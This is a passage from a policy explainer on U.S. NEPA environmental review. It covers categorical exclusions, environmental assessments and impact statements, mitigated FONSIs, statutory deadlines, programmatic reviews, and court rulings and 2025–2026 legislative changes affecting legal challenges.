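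Allowing changes to the project seems sensible. If moving a battery 200 feet solves the problem, a long study of the original site would achieve nothing. The other option is more worrying because the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) has also changed the test officials apply. Under CEQ's since-rescinded rule, *40 C.F.R. § 1501.4*, agencies had to look for circumstances in which an action "may have a significant effect". Under the 2026 guidance, they consider whether the action "is likely to have a reasonably foreseeable significant adverse effect".

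For the untested battery, the answer to the old question is yes, because the battery may cause a serious fire. Nobody knows the answer to the new question, and an official could treat that as a no. An official who then used the exclusion would skip the assessment that NEPA otherwise requires when significance is unknown. The loose reading of "normally" makes it more important that this check works.

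Officials do not always have to explain in writing why they used an exclusion. Scarlett asks for a concise explanation when an official finds an extraordinary circumstance and uses the exclusion anyway, or combines several exclusions for one action. In ordinary cases, each agency decides whether and how to document its use of an exclusion. The Department of Energy began posting its determinations online in 2009, and in 2024 it said that those for battery projects would generally appear within two weeks. If an agency keeps no such record, outsiders are unlikely to find a project that should not have qualified.

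### What changed between 2010 and 2026

CEQ issued its earlier guidance in 2010, months after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Regulators had approved the well under an old exclusion. The table draws on the Center for Progressive Reform's account of that guidance and on *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions*, in which the law firm Greenberg Traurig compares that guidance with the revised version.

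| Question | 2010 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Must the agency take public comments on a new exclusion? | Yes | No, unless another law requires it |
| Must it verify past FONSIs that it uses as evidence? | Yes | No, though it may use follow-up data |
| How often should it review old exclusions? | At least every seven years | No set interval |
| May it combine exclusions for one action? | Discouraged | Yes, if its procedures allow it |
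| When should it document the use of an exclusion? | When the lack of significant effects is not obvious | When it finds extraordinary circumstances or combines exclusions; otherwise it sets its own policy |

*CEQ's Updated CATEX Guidance* (2026), from the environmental consultancy The Clark Group, describes the treatment of extraordinary circumstances as a clarification. Greenberg Traurig lists the option of modifying a project as one of the changes and compares it to a mitigated FONSI, a finding of no significant impact that depends on modifications to reduce the project's effects. The firm also warns that an agency that skips public comment may break other laws, which would put companies that rely on the exclusion at risk.

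The loss of the seven-year review may matter most in the long run, because the wording of an exclusion can stay the same while companies build larger machines or move into more fragile places. Scarlett's examples of reasons for removing an exclusion include disuse and a change in the agency's legal powers, but not the discovery of unexpected harm. An agency could certainly act on such harm, but without regular reviews it might never discover it.

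Dropping a fixed review interval has some merit. Reviewing 2,000 exclusions every seven years would mean nearly 300 reviews a year, many of them for things like office supplies. A schedule based on possible harm would have avoided most of that work and kept the reviews that matter. In 2010, CEQ had already suggested starting with the oldest and potentially most harmful exclusions.

### Borrowing another agency's exclusion

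Since 2023, an agency has been able to adopt an exclusion from another agency's list. It must consult the agency that created the exclusion about whether the new use is appropriate, tell the public which exclusion it plans to use, and document the adoption. It doesn't have to write a new substantiation record or consult CEQ. Scarlett encourages agencies to adopt a suitable exclusion before creating their own, and cautions them against requiring public comment on the adoption. CEQ has built a searchable database, the Categorical Exclusion Explorer, to help agencies find suitable exclusions.

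The main argument for borrowing exclusions is speed. Bloomberg Law's *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026) reported that an exclusion can cut permitting from several years to a few weeks in the most extreme cases. Borrowing also makes agencies more consistent. If two agencies repair the same kind of trail on neighboring land, it makes little sense for one to use an exclusion while the other writes an assessment each time, or for both to collect the same evidence.

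An agency may have shown a class of actions to be harmless only in its own setting. The Department of Energy faced this problem when it first supported its powerline exclusion with assessments from two of its own power agencies, Bonneville and the Western Area Power Administration. Commenters pointed out that the exclusion would apply to the whole country, so the department added seven assessments from other agencies, covering states such as Kentucky, Mississippi and Wisconsin. An agency that borrows the exclusion for a different region or purpose does not have to gather evidence in the same way. It also borrows only the text of the exclusion and does not get Bonneville's staff to monitor the contractors.

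This gap could be serious for reactors. The Department of Energy justifies its reactor exclusion partly by citing its own nuclear safety regulations, which apply to its own facilities. The department acknowledged that these regulations would not bind another agency that borrowed the exclusion, and suggested that such an agency either adopt them voluntarily or explain how other standards provide the same safety.

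An agency that has borrowed another agency's exclusion may also keep using it after the original agency has changed or removed it, "as long as the rationale supporting the categorical exclusion remains valid". Whether this is safe depends on why the original agency changed or removed it. For example, if that agency simply stopped building batteries, its evidence about them is as good as before, but if it found that the batteries were catching fire, the borrower should stop using the exclusion too. The original agency is supposed to publish its reasons, but the borrower has to notice them and judge for itself whether an exclusion that saves it time is still justified.

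## How do assessments and full impact statements work?

If no exclusion fits a project, the agency must write either an environmental assessment or a full impact statement. Congress added the rule for choosing between them to NEPA in June 2023, as part of a deal to raise the debt ceiling. Under *The Public Health and Welfare*, the title of the U.S. Code that contains NEPA, an agency must write a full statement if its action has a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect" on the environment. It must write an assessment if the action has no such effect, or if the significance of the effect is unknown.

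In a few cases an agency writes neither an assessment nor an impact statement, even though no exclusion applies. One is when the agency has no discretion over the action. If the law requires an official to license anyone who meets fixed criteria, and those criteria don't allow the official to consider environmental factors, a study could not change the decision.

### When nobody knows how large the effect is

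When the effect is unknown, an assessment, the middle level of review, is a sensible first step because it costs less than a full statement and may settle the question. The decision is harder when the assessment leaves the question open.

CEQ's 1978 definition counted highly uncertain effects and unknown risks toward significance. An agency that had assessed the untested battery and still did not know how it would burn therefore had a reason to prepare a full statement. The 2023 rule has no such factor and gives no instructions for effects that are still unknown after an assessment.

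The agency may also use any reliable data source, and it must do new research only if the research is essential to "a reasoned choice among alternatives" and its cost and time are not unreasonable. This test suits a full statement better than an assessment. For example, burning a sample battery might be the only way to learn whether a fire would be serious, but an agency choosing between two similar sites could argue that the result would not affect its choice.

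An official who still didn't know whether a project's effects would be significant would have trouble writing an honest finding of no significant impact (FONSI), because the Council on Environmental Quality, in its template for agency procedures, asks for the reasons the project "will not" have a significant effect. But the official might argue that a harm nobody can predict is not reasonably foreseeable. Uncertainty would then be a reason for less study, whereas the 1978 regulations treated it as a reason for more.

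The template also brings in probability, because it calls for a full statement when an action is "likely" to have reasonably foreseeable significant effects. If engineers see a one-in-ten chance that drilling under a stream will crack its bed and drain the water, they have foreseen the effect, so the statute arguably requires a full statement. But an official following the template could call the effect unlikely and write an assessment instead.

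### What an assessment contains

Under CEQ's template, an assessment briefly discusses:

- the purpose of the action and the need for it;
- alternatives, to the extent the Act requires them;
- the reasonably foreseeable effects of the action and the alternatives.

For the short pipeline across a stream, the agency would explain why the company wants to cross there, consider whether the company could hang the pipe from an existing bridge, and estimate how the digging would affect the water and the fish. It would also record the limits of its analysis. If mud might drift toward a town's water intake five miles away, the agency has to explain why it did or did not study effects that far away. Critics can then argue that it set those limits in the wrong place.

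The company may write the assessment or pay a contractor to write it, under the agency's supervision. This saves the agency's staff work and draws on the people who know the project best. Those people also have the strongest interest in finding no significant effect, so the assessment's reliability depends a good deal on how closely the agency checks it.

An agency may announce that it is starting an assessment, but the template does not require it to, so neighbors may first hear of the pipeline from the finished assessment.

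During the review, the agency may not take any action on the proposal that would harm the environment or limit the choice of reasonable alternatives. The company can keep designing the pipeline. If it has applied for federal money, the agency may also let it buy land and order equipment with long delivery times. These steps don't muddy the stream, but a company that already owns the land on both banks will resist moving the crossing.

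### Changing the project to avoid the full study

Suppose the company plans to dig its trench in spring, and the assessment shows that mud would bury the eggs of a fish that spawns nowhere else in the valley. The agency considers this effect significant, so the company can either wait for a full statement or change the plan. It offers to drill beneath the streambed, work only in the fall and replant the banks. The agency assesses the revised project, concludes that the remaining effects are not significant, and issues a mitigated FONSI based on those changes.

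The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) wrote this practice into its 2024 regulations, which it has since rescinded, but the template still provides for it. CEQ's *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)*, a set of questions and answers about the 2023 amendments, listed mitigated FONSIs as one way to help agencies meet their deadlines.

The practice also benefits the environment. The company has a strong reason to change its plan, because doing so gets it a shorter review, and it makes the changes before digging starts, when they are cheapest. A full statement creates no comparable pressure, because an agency can describe a harm at length and then permit all of it, as the ski resort case showed. An agency that relies on a mitigated FONSI has to conclude that the changes bring the harm below the level of significance.

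But a mitigated FONSI is sound only if the promised mitigation happens. Under the template, the finding may rest on requirements that the agency can enforce or on "voluntary mitigation commitments". NEPA gives an agency no power to impose protective measures, so that power has to come from another law, often through a condition in a permit or grant. If the company never replants the banks, the agency can act against it if replanting was a permit condition, but may have little recourse if it skipped the full study because of a voluntary promise.

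Someone also has to visit the site to check that the promised measures are carried out. The template tells agencies to state "any applicable" monitoring or enforcement provisions, so a finding can include none. Bonneville's own staff monitor the contractors on its powerlines, but an agency that issues hundreds of permits to private companies may never visit most of the sites. Only evidence from finished projects can show how often companies keep these promises, and whether the measures work when they do.

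Even a company that keeps every promise has reason to reduce the harm only to just below the threshold for significance. If ten companies each did this on the same stream, they might ruin it together. And because the agency doesn't prepare a full impact statement, it may never seriously compare the project with a route that avoids the stream.

A mitigated FONSI therefore makes sense when the fix is simple, well tested and easy to inspect. It is easy to check whether a company drilled under the stream or dug through it, but much harder to verify a promise to restore a marsh over twenty years. If the restoration fails, the pipeline will already have been in the ground for years.

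### What a full statement adds

If the company refuses to change its plan, the agency moves on to the full statement. The main stages are as follows.

1. **Notice of intent.** The agency announces the statement and asks the public for comments on alternatives, effects and relevant studies.
2. **Scoping.** It decides which issues deserve analysis and sets the others aside. Under the template, a public scoping process is optional, and agencies should require scoping activities only where they demonstrably make the review more efficient.
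3. **Analysis.** It studies the effects, the means of reducing them and a reasonable range of alternatives, including the harm that might follow from doing nothing.
4. **Comments.** It obtains comments from federal agencies with relevant authority or expertise and from appropriate state, tribal and local environmental agencies. It may also ask the public.
5. **Record of decision.** After publishing the statement, it issues a document explaining what it has decided and why.

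The alternatives must be technically and economically feasible and must serve the purpose of the action, so the agency's wording of the purpose can settle much of the outcome. If the purpose of the pipeline is to carry gas across the valley, the agency will compare routes, but if it is to heat the town on the other side, the agency might also have to consider electric heating. When a company has applied for a permit, the company's goals can inform the purpose under the template. This keeps the agency from studying projects that nobody has offered to build, but it gives the applicant some influence over which alternatives its project is compared with.

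The agency must respond in the statement to substantive comments. It can change an alternative, study a new one, add evidence, correct a mistake or briefly explain why it has done nothing. These options are useful only if people have an analysis to comment on. For decades CEQ's regulations required agencies to seek public comment on a draft, but those regulations are no longer in force, and the Act itself does not mention drafts. The public is now guaranteed a chance to comment only when the agency issues its notice of intent, before it has published its analysis.

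People who comment early can tell an agency about a spawning bed it has overlooked, but they need to see the analysis to point out that the agency has miscounted the fish. The disagreement over the deer at Sandy Butte would have been hard to discover before either side had published a number. State wildlife officials might still see the analysis in time, because agencies must consult some outside governments, but a local citizens' group has no assurance of seeing it.

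### Page limits and deadlines

The 2023 amendments limited both the length of the documents and the time to complete them.

| | Environmental assessment | Environmental impact statement |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | 75 pages | 150 pages, or 300 for a proposal of "extraordinary complexity" |
| Deadline | 1 year | 2 years |

Citations and appendices don't count toward the page limits. An agency could easily evade the limits by moving its analysis into an appendix, so CEQ's template reserves appendices for supporting material such as scientific tables and calculations.

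Under the U.S. Code's *Timely and unified Federal reviews*, the time limit starts at the earliest of three events that apply: the agency determines that it must write the document, tells the applicant that an application for a right-of-way is complete, or issues a notice of intent. Because the agency controls all three steps, a slow agency can postpone the start, for example by repeatedly asking the applicant for more information.

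An agency that cannot finish in time may extend the deadline in writing after consulting the applicant, but only by as much time as it needs. Every year, it must also report missed deadlines to two congressional committees and explain them. The first reports were due in June 2025. Roll Call's *Debt measure alters environmental law, but less than GOP hoped* (2023) noted that applicants may also sue an agency that misses a deadline.

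Under these provisions, a missed deadline does not approve the project. The pipeline company can ask a court to hurry the agency, but it cannot dig in the meantime. Anyone who sets a time limit for human review of an AI system's decisions also has to choose whether a decision goes ahead when the reviewer misses the deadline. If it does, decisions will get the least review when reviewers are busiest.

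CEQ's template treats the deadlines as Congress's judgment of how much study is reasonable. When the time runs out, the agency is to publish as complete a document as possible. It may extend the deadline only if the document is too incomplete for an adequate analysis. A responsible official must certify that the analysis is adequate and that anything the agency treated briefly or left out to save space was, in the agency's judgment, unimportant.

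There is a good case for some limit, because an agency can always commission one more survey. But a fixed period suits some questions better than others. In a one-year assessment, the agency can observe the fish through one spawning season at most, and if that year is unusually wet, it will have no ordinary year for comparison. The pressure also comes mostly from the applicant, whom the agency must consult about an extension. The amendments give people living downstream no similar right to ask for more time.

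Congress has since gone further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which became law on December 3, 2026 (CBS News, *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*). The law firm Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026) summarizes the version the Senate passed, which keeps the one-year and two-year deadlines. Under that version, apart from doing nothing, agencies would consider only alternatives that meet both the project's purpose and the sponsor's goals, which would give the sponsor more influence over the comparison.

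The bill's sponsors introduced it in September and planned to amend it, so some details may have changed before it became law. According to National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026), the September version gave agencies 60 days to check whether an application was complete and another 60 to choose the level of review. These deadlines would address the problem of the late start. The bill also required a FONSI within seven days of an assessment, unless the agency decided to write a full statement. After a full statement, the agency had 45 days to issue a record of decision.

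National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026) adds that the September version required no public comment on drafts and capped the comment period on the notice of intent at 75 days. Agencies that missed publication deadlines would face consequences such as travel restrictions. Such restrictions may work on officials who are merely slow, but they would not help an office with too few biologists and might encourage it to publish weaker studies to meet the deadline.

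### Studying a whole program once

An agency that expects many similar projects can study them together in a *programmatic review*, which covers a whole policy, plan or group of related actions. It can then rely on that study in shorter reviews of individual actions, a practice called *tiering*.

Suppose an agency wants to open a desert valley to solar farms. It could study the valley's groundwater, tortoises and roads once, and decide which areas to leave alone. Later reviews would concentrate on each farm's site. In its template, CEQ suggests grouping actions by location, by similarities such as timing or method, or by a technology's stage of development.

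Besides avoiding repetition, a programmatic review can reveal harm that builds up across projects. If twenty solar farms in a valley pump from the same aquifer, someone reviewing one farm may see only a modest demand for water, but a review of the whole valley would show the combined demand. Programmatic reviews matter more now that some agencies ordinarily don't consider separate projects when they review an individual one.

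The danger is that both documents will omit the same question. The valley study may leave the tortoise burrows for later because nobody has chosen the sites yet, and the official reviewing a particular farm may assume that the valley study covered them. To tier properly, an agency has to state which questions it has settled and which it has postponed.

Under the U.S. Code's *Programmatic environmental document*, an agency may rely on a programmatic study only if judicial review of it was available, so that outsiders had a way to challenge the study on which the shorter reviews depend. The 2023 amendments allow reliance for five years unless substantial new circumstances or information arise. After that, the agency must re-examine the analysis and briefly document why it is still valid. The September version of the new law extended the period to ten years, which is probably harmless for a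 soil map but a long time for a study of battery technology.

Agencies rarely use programmatic or tiered reviews. In its September 2026 report, Clean Air Task Force examined 1,326 assessments and full statements for low-carbon energy, including nuclear power and electricity transmission. Only 161 (12 percent) were programmatic or tiered.

| Type of review | Median days from start to decision |
|---|---|
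| Standard assessment | 421 |
| Tiered assessment | 734 |
| Tiered full statement | 593 |
| Programmatic full statement | 914 |
| Standard full statement | 1,087 |

Tiered full statements took about 16 months less than standard ones, but tiered assessments took about ten months longer than standard assessments. Clean Air Task Force suggests that tiering saves time when it lets an agency write an assessment for a project that would otherwise have needed a full statement. This is plausible, since a median of 734 days is still about a year less than one of 1,087, but the medians don't show how many of those projects would have needed a full statement. The samples are small and the durations overlap considerably, so the report treats the results as indicating only the direction of the differences.

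The times for tiered reviews also exclude the programmatic study that comes first. If the medians are typical, a programmatic statement followed by one tiered statement takes 1,507 days, compared with 1,087 for a single standard statement. For two projects, the totals are nearly equal, at 2,100 days with tiering and 2,174 without. Tiering saves more time with each additional project.

This calculation is rough, because elapsed time doesn't measure the amount of work and the projects in each group may differ. It also treats all waiting as equally harmful. If an agency studies a valley before any company has applied to build there, the 914 days delay nobody. But if only one company applies before the study goes out of date, the agency will have done more work than if it had waited for the application.

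## How do courts police the choice of review level?

No agency enforces NEPA, so people whom a project would harm have to challenge the choice of review level in court. Judges have heard such cases since the early 1970s, but the Supreme Court made them harder to win in 2025, and Congress reduced the remedies available to successful challengers in 2026.

### Who can sue, and what they must prove

The America First Policy Institute, which wants faster permitting, points out in *Revisiting Judicial Review* that NEPA itself gives nobody a right to sue. Challengers instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets people ask a federal court to review an agency's decision. They must show that the decision harms them concretely. A hiker who regularly uses the valley where a company wants to lay a pipeline could probably sue, but someone who merely dislikes pipelines could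 not.

The judges don't decide whether the project is wise. They ask whether the agency took a "hard look" at the environmental consequences and whether its decision was "arbitrary and capricious". In *Sierra Club v. Bosworth* (2007), Judge David Thompson of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, listed four ways to fail the second test. An agency acts arbitrarily if it:

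- based its decision on something Congress did not mean it to weigh;
- ignored a major part of the problem;
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence it had;
- gave an explanation too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise.

Challengers therefore have a better chance if they can point to something the agency ignored. A judge doesn't need to know much about fish to see that an assessment never mentions a spawning bed. If the assessment discusses the bed and concludes that the eggs will survive, the judge will usually accept the agency's view.

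If the agency loses, the court sends the decision back for more work (a remand). Under the law as it stood until December 2026, the court could also *vacate* (cancel) the approval or order the company to stop work. Judges did not always go that far, because they weighed the seriousness of the agency's mistake against the disruption of canceling the approval. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, describes three appeals that year about the right remedy, and in all three the judges left the agency's action in place.

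### An exclusion struck down

The *Bosworth* case concerned a categorical exclusion that the Forest Service created in 2003. The exclusion covered thinning and similar work on up to 1,000 acres, and controlled burning on up to 4,500 acres, in any national forest. Its aim was to remove dry wood and brush that could fuel wildfires, which had burned more than 8.4 million acres in 2000.

The Service appeared to have strong evidence for the exclusion, with data on 2,500 earlier projects covering more than 2.5 million acres. But when its deputy chief asked for the data, he also announced that he intended to create the exclusion. The judges concluded that the Service had gathered the evidence to justify a decision it had already made. They also found that it had not properly considered the combined effect of many such projects and had defined the class of excluded projects too loosely.

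The projects in the case show why combined effects mattered. One, in California's Eldorado National Forest, involved logging 984 acres and burning 4,149, just under both limits. The Service planned at least 15 projects under the exclusion in that forest alone, covering more than 8,000 acres. Each could qualify without anyone studying their combined effects.

The Ninth Circuit ordered the Service to stop using the exclusion until it had adequately assessed the exclusion's significance. A successful challenge to an exclusion can affect far more land than a challenge to one project, because the agency can no longer use the exclusion for any project in the class. It may also be easier to prepare, since the agency has to publish its reasons for creating the class but may write almost nothing when it applies the exclusion to a particular project. The argument about combined effects would be harder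 to make today, because CEQ no longer asks agencies to show that the actions in a class are harmless when taken together.

### Public opposition and expert dispute

When an agency stops at an assessment, its opponents have to show that it should have written a full statement. Under CEQ's 1978 definition, one way was to show that the effects were "highly controversial". Courts had mostly agreed that this meant a dispute about the effects, not mere unpopularity. Two cases in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., clarified how serious the dispute had to be.

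*National Parks Conservation Association v. Semonite* (2019) concerned a power line across the James River in Virginia, with 17 towers in the water near the site of the Jamestown settlement. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for building in rivers, wrote an environmental assessment and found no significant impact. The court ruled that the Corps had to write a full environmental impact statement because the National Park Service and other bodies with expertise in historic places had criticized its method of judging the visual damage, and continued to do so after the Corps revised its work. Many members of the public had also objected to the view, but their objections alone would not have been enough to require a full statement.

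In *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2021), the Corps had used an environmental assessment to approve an oil pipeline under Lake Oahe, a reservoir that supplies the tribe's water. The tribe's experts argued, among other things, that the leak detection system could miss a slow leak, and that the Corps had paid too little attention to the operator's safety record and to the difficulty of cleaning up a spill in winter. The Corps had replied to these points, but the court held that a reply was not enough if it left a serious objection unresolved, and required a full environmental impact statement.

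By contrast, a group that opposed a plan for managing wild horses in Oregon lost in the Ninth Circuit in February 2025. Danko and colleagues report that the Forest Service had relied on two genetic studies of the herd and on outside experts, and had explained its reasoning. The group disputed the studies' methods and results, but the judges treated this as quibbling and repeated that opposition alone does not amount to controversy.

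Requiring a dispute among experts favors opponents who can pay for expert criticism. The Park Service and a large tribe could supply it, but a small town may not be able to hire an engineer. A rich opponent might also pay experts to create a dispute. Requiring objections to be serious and unresolved gives some protection against this, since an agency should be able to answer a weak criticism.

Neither victory stopped the project. The Virginia company had already built its line, and a trial court later let the line stay in place while the Corps wrote the statement. In the *Standing Rock* case, the appeals court canceled the Corps's permission for the crossing but reversed an order to shut the pipeline down, and the oil kept flowing.

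Both decisions also relied on the 1978 factors, which CEQ has since withdrawn. An opponent today would probably have to argue that the agency failed to take a hard look because it left expert criticism unanswered.

### A low bar in the Ninth Circuit

The Ninth Circuit issued 231 of the 471 appellate NEPA decisions from 2006 to 2025, so its approach has mattered more than any other court's. Under its traditional standard, an agency must write a full statement if challengers raise "substantial questions" about whether a project *may* have a significant effect, even if they don't prove that it will. If a company wanted to dig a trench through a stream in spring, its opponents would need credible evidence that the mud might bury fish eggs. The standard is close to the rule Judge Friendly wanted in the Foley Square jail case.

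The court applied a similarly demanding approach in 2025 to a federal program that kills predators in Nevada to protect livestock. The agency had written an assessment and found no significant impact. The judges objected that it:

- had not considered whether 600 pounds of lead ammunition would be concentrated in particular places;
- had not dealt adequately with the danger from its cyanide devices;
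- had relied on older studies of lethal control without engaging with newer ones that disagreed;
- had been unclear about whether the program included one type of federal land, which made a difference of more than 1.4 million acres.

The court canceled the assessment and the finding. It told the agency to reconsider whether a full statement was needed, but did not order one.

A low standard of proof for challengers gives agencies a reason to choose a higher level of review. Suppose a full statement takes two years longer than an assessment, and losing a lawsuit would delay the project by five years. An official who only wants to avoid delay should write the full statement if the chance of losing a case over the assessment is above 40 percent, because 40 percent of five years is two years. If challengers had to prove that harm *will* occur, that chance might be 20 percent, and the official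 would choose the assessment. If they only had to show that harm *may* occur, it might be 50 percent, and the official would choose the full statement.

These numbers are invented, and opponents can sue over full statements too, but the example shows how the court's standard can change the level of review for the same project. Some pressure toward fuller review is useful, because an agency that wants to build something otherwise has good reason to choose the shorter study. But a harmless project may also get a full statement because it has determined opponents. An AI system penalized only for failing to escalate would have a similar reason to escalate too much.

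The pressure on agencies was evidently not overwhelming, since the Forest Service, which manages a great deal of land in the western states, still wrote far more assessments than full statements. An agency that fears a lawsuit can also write a longer assessment, which may protect it in court at a lower cost than a full statement.

It is unclear how much of the "substantial questions" standard will last. The 2023 amendments require a full statement when an action *has* a reasonably foreseeable significant effect, so agencies can argue that showing it *may* have one is no longer enough.

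### The Uinta Basin railway

In 2020 a group of Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, to approve an 88-mile line from the oil fields of the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. Trains would carry crude oil to refineries, many of them on the Gulf Coast. The Board wrote a full environmental impact statement, which ran to more than 3,600 pages with its technical reports. The Board acknowledged that the railway could lead to more drilling and refining but did not study those effects in detail. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington canceled the statement and the approval.

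All eight justices who took part in *Seven County* voted to reverse that ruling. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion for five of them made two main changes. First, courts must give agencies "substantial deference" on how detailed a study should be, which alternatives to include and which effects to cover. Judges should accept any choice within a "broad zone of reasonableness", as long as the agency explains it reasonably.

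Second, an agency does not have to study the effects, even foreseeable ones, of projects that are separate in time or place from the one under review, or of projects over which it has no authority. The Board could not regulate oil wells in Utah or refineries in Louisiana, so it could leave their effects out of its study. It still had to consider the railway's own distant effects, such as fish killed fifty miles downstream if the railway polluted a river.

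The second change affects the level of review because an effect that an agency may ignore cannot make a project significant. If a short road would open a forest to logging by other companies, the agency might need to prepare only an assessment for the road, even if most of the harm would come from the logging.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the other three justices, reached the same result on narrower grounds. She wrote that the result "follows inexorably from our precedent", according to the law firm Fredrikson, which expected lower courts to disagree about how much the ruling had changed the law.

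### What lower courts have done since

Most lower courts have read the *Seven County* decision broadly. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review of 44 decisions by trial and appeals courts, found that agencies had won more than 80 percent of them. According to the American College of Environmental Lawyers, an appellate panel in Washington said "the era of searching NEPA review is over".

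The Supreme Court's case concerned a full statement, but appeals courts soon applied the decision to assessments. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, lawyers at Latham & Watkins, describe two examples. The Ninth Circuit called the decision "fully applicable" in a case about an assessment of effects on a threatened species. The Eighth Circuit thought deference had "even greater force" for assessments because they are shorter and less demanding than full statements.

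The Eighth Circuit's reasoning makes sense for the amount of detail in an assessment. It is less convincing for the decision not to write a full statement, which rests on the assessment. If courts defer more to an agency when its study is shorter, they supervise it less closely when it has done less work.

Courts have treated exclusions similarly. In October 2025 the Eleventh Circuit rejected an argument that certain projects were too large for an Army Corps exclusion. The judges noted that the regulation allowed the Corps to use the exclusion after determining that a project was minor and had no significant effects.

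Agencies still lose occasionally. In a case WilmerHale describes, a trial court in Washington State canceled a Forest Service analysis because its maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on properly. A court in Alaska ruled that the Service had defined a project's purpose so narrowly that it had effectively settled the outcome in advance. Both cases were about the content of the analysis, so they don't show that courts will still overturn an agency's choice of review level.

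Agencies' clearest recent defeats over the choice of review level came in 2025, before the Supreme Court ruled. One was the Nevada predator case. In the other, the appeals court in Washington held that the Department of Transportation had not taken a hard look at public safety, and so had acted arbitrarily in not writing a full statement for its rule on moving liquefied natural gas by rail.

Danko and colleagues counted 32 substantive NEPA decisions by appeals courts in 2025. Agencies won 22, lost 3 and had mixed results in 6. In the remaining case, over a land exchange involving the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes, the Interior Department lost, but the majority did not rule on NEPA. Danko and colleagues exclude that case from their percentages, so agencies won 22 of 31, or 71 percent.

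| 2025 appellate decisions | Number | Agency won outright |
|---|---|---|
| Before *Seven County* | 19 | 58% |
| After *Seven County* | 12 | 92% |
| All decisions with a NEPA ruling | 31 | 71% |

The first row is the year's total minus the later decisions. The difference is large, but there were few cases and the two groups were not alike. A third of the later decisions involved the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines and won all eight of its cases that year. The tally is also slightly rough, because it lists the Department of Transportation as winning all three of its cases even though the department lost a case over transporting gas by rail.

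Agencies won outright in 60 percent of the 15 cases about environmental assessments and 83 percent of the 12 about full impact statements. This fits the idea that a shorter study is harder to defend, though a few different results would have closed the gap.

Challengers have one promising argument left. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* said that judges must defer to agencies on science but not on what the law means. Whether mud will reach the fish eggs is a scientific question, but whether killing a tenth of them counts as "significant" is at least partly a question about what the statute means. Appeals courts have so far tended to defer to agencies anyway.

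### Does deference reduce paperwork or remove the check?

Supporters of deference blame judges for the length of NEPA documents. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which litigates for business interests, argues that Congress gave little guidance on what a statement must contain, so judges invented the requirements case by case. An agency might lose because its data were slightly old or because it left out one more alternative. Officials responded by including everything, and the railway statement came to about 41 pages per mile of track.

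If this account is right, deference should shorten documents without much loss, because agencies wrote many of the pages to satisfy judges. Officials might also stop writing full statements for projects that need only an assessment. The account is plausible, since agencies will add pages if they can lose a lawsuit for leaving something out but never for including too much. But the high success rates don't show that documents have become shorter or that any material left out was useless.

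Opponents reply that the courts were the only outside body that could make an agency obey NEPA. Stanford law professor Deborah Sivas told KUNM in *Environmental review bill would sharply restrict public challenges to federal projects* (2025) that recent changes to their procedures gave agencies a lot of discretion "with very little public oversight or accountability". An agency that expects judges to accept nearly any explanation has less reason to look for harm that would delay its project.

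Deference is reasonable when an agency's biologists have studied a stream and disagree with other biologists about the number of fish. It is riskier when the agency decides that nobody needs to study the stream, because the agency benefits directly from that decision and the judge has much less evidence to check it. A court could defer to the agency on the details of a study while closely examining its choice of review level, but the appellate decisions since *Seven County* have not generally made that distinction.

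### The SPEED Act and the law that replaced it

Congress then limited lawsuits directly. The House passed the SPEED Act 221–196 in December 2025, but it never became law under that name. Senators negotiated their own bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which they said included provisions from the House bills. The Senate passed it 62–33 in November 2026, the House approved it 249–176 on December 1, and President Trump signed it on December 3.

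The two bills had much in common. The table draws on Mondaq's *SPEED Act Passes House* and on Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Senate's version of the act that became law.

| | Earlier law | SPEED Act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Usually six years | 150 days | 150 days |
| Who may sue | People the action harms | If the agency took comments, only people who filed a substantive and unique one | People who show direct harm and objected earlier in detailed comments |
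| If the agency violated NEPA | The court could require more study, cancel the approval or halt the project | More study only; the approval stays in force during a 180-day correction period | Correction within 180 days; the project may continue |

The 2026 act also sends NEPA cases straight to an appeals court. A judge can temporarily halt a project only if it probably violates a law other than NEPA or the National Historic Preservation Act.

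Shorter deadlines for lawsuits help because, as Cox, Castle & Nicholson point out, the possibility of a suit years later worries a project's lenders, even though opponents usually sue early. Requiring earlier objections also seems fair, because an agency can fix a problem more cheaply before it approves anything. But if the agency takes comments only before it publishes its analysis, people must object in detail to mistakes they have not yet seen.

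The limit on remedies is probably the biggest change. Writing for Earthjustice, Sankar (2026) argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that without meaningful remedies, NEPA will be almost impossible to enforce, especially against officials acting in bad faith. "Ignore" may be too strong, since an agency that loses in court must still correct its work. But if a company keeps building a pipeline in the meantime, the new study may recommend a better route after the pipeline is in the ground.

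The new rule also affects the official's choice between an assessment and a full statement. In the earlier example, the full statement was the safer choice when the chance of losing was above 40 percent, because a defeat would delay the project by five years. If the project can continue after a defeat, losing causes almost no delay. Even an official who was certain to lose could get the project built sooner by writing the assessment.

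Opponents of a project will probably turn to other laws to stop it. Cox, Castle & Nicholson expect more claims under the Endangered Species Act and the main law on federal land management, because the new limits on remedies do not cover them. A court may therefore still halt a project that threatens a protected owl. But construction may continue even after neighbors win a NEPA case if the project's main effects are noise and heavy traffic and no other law forbids them.

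## How much delay comes from the reviews and the lawsuits?

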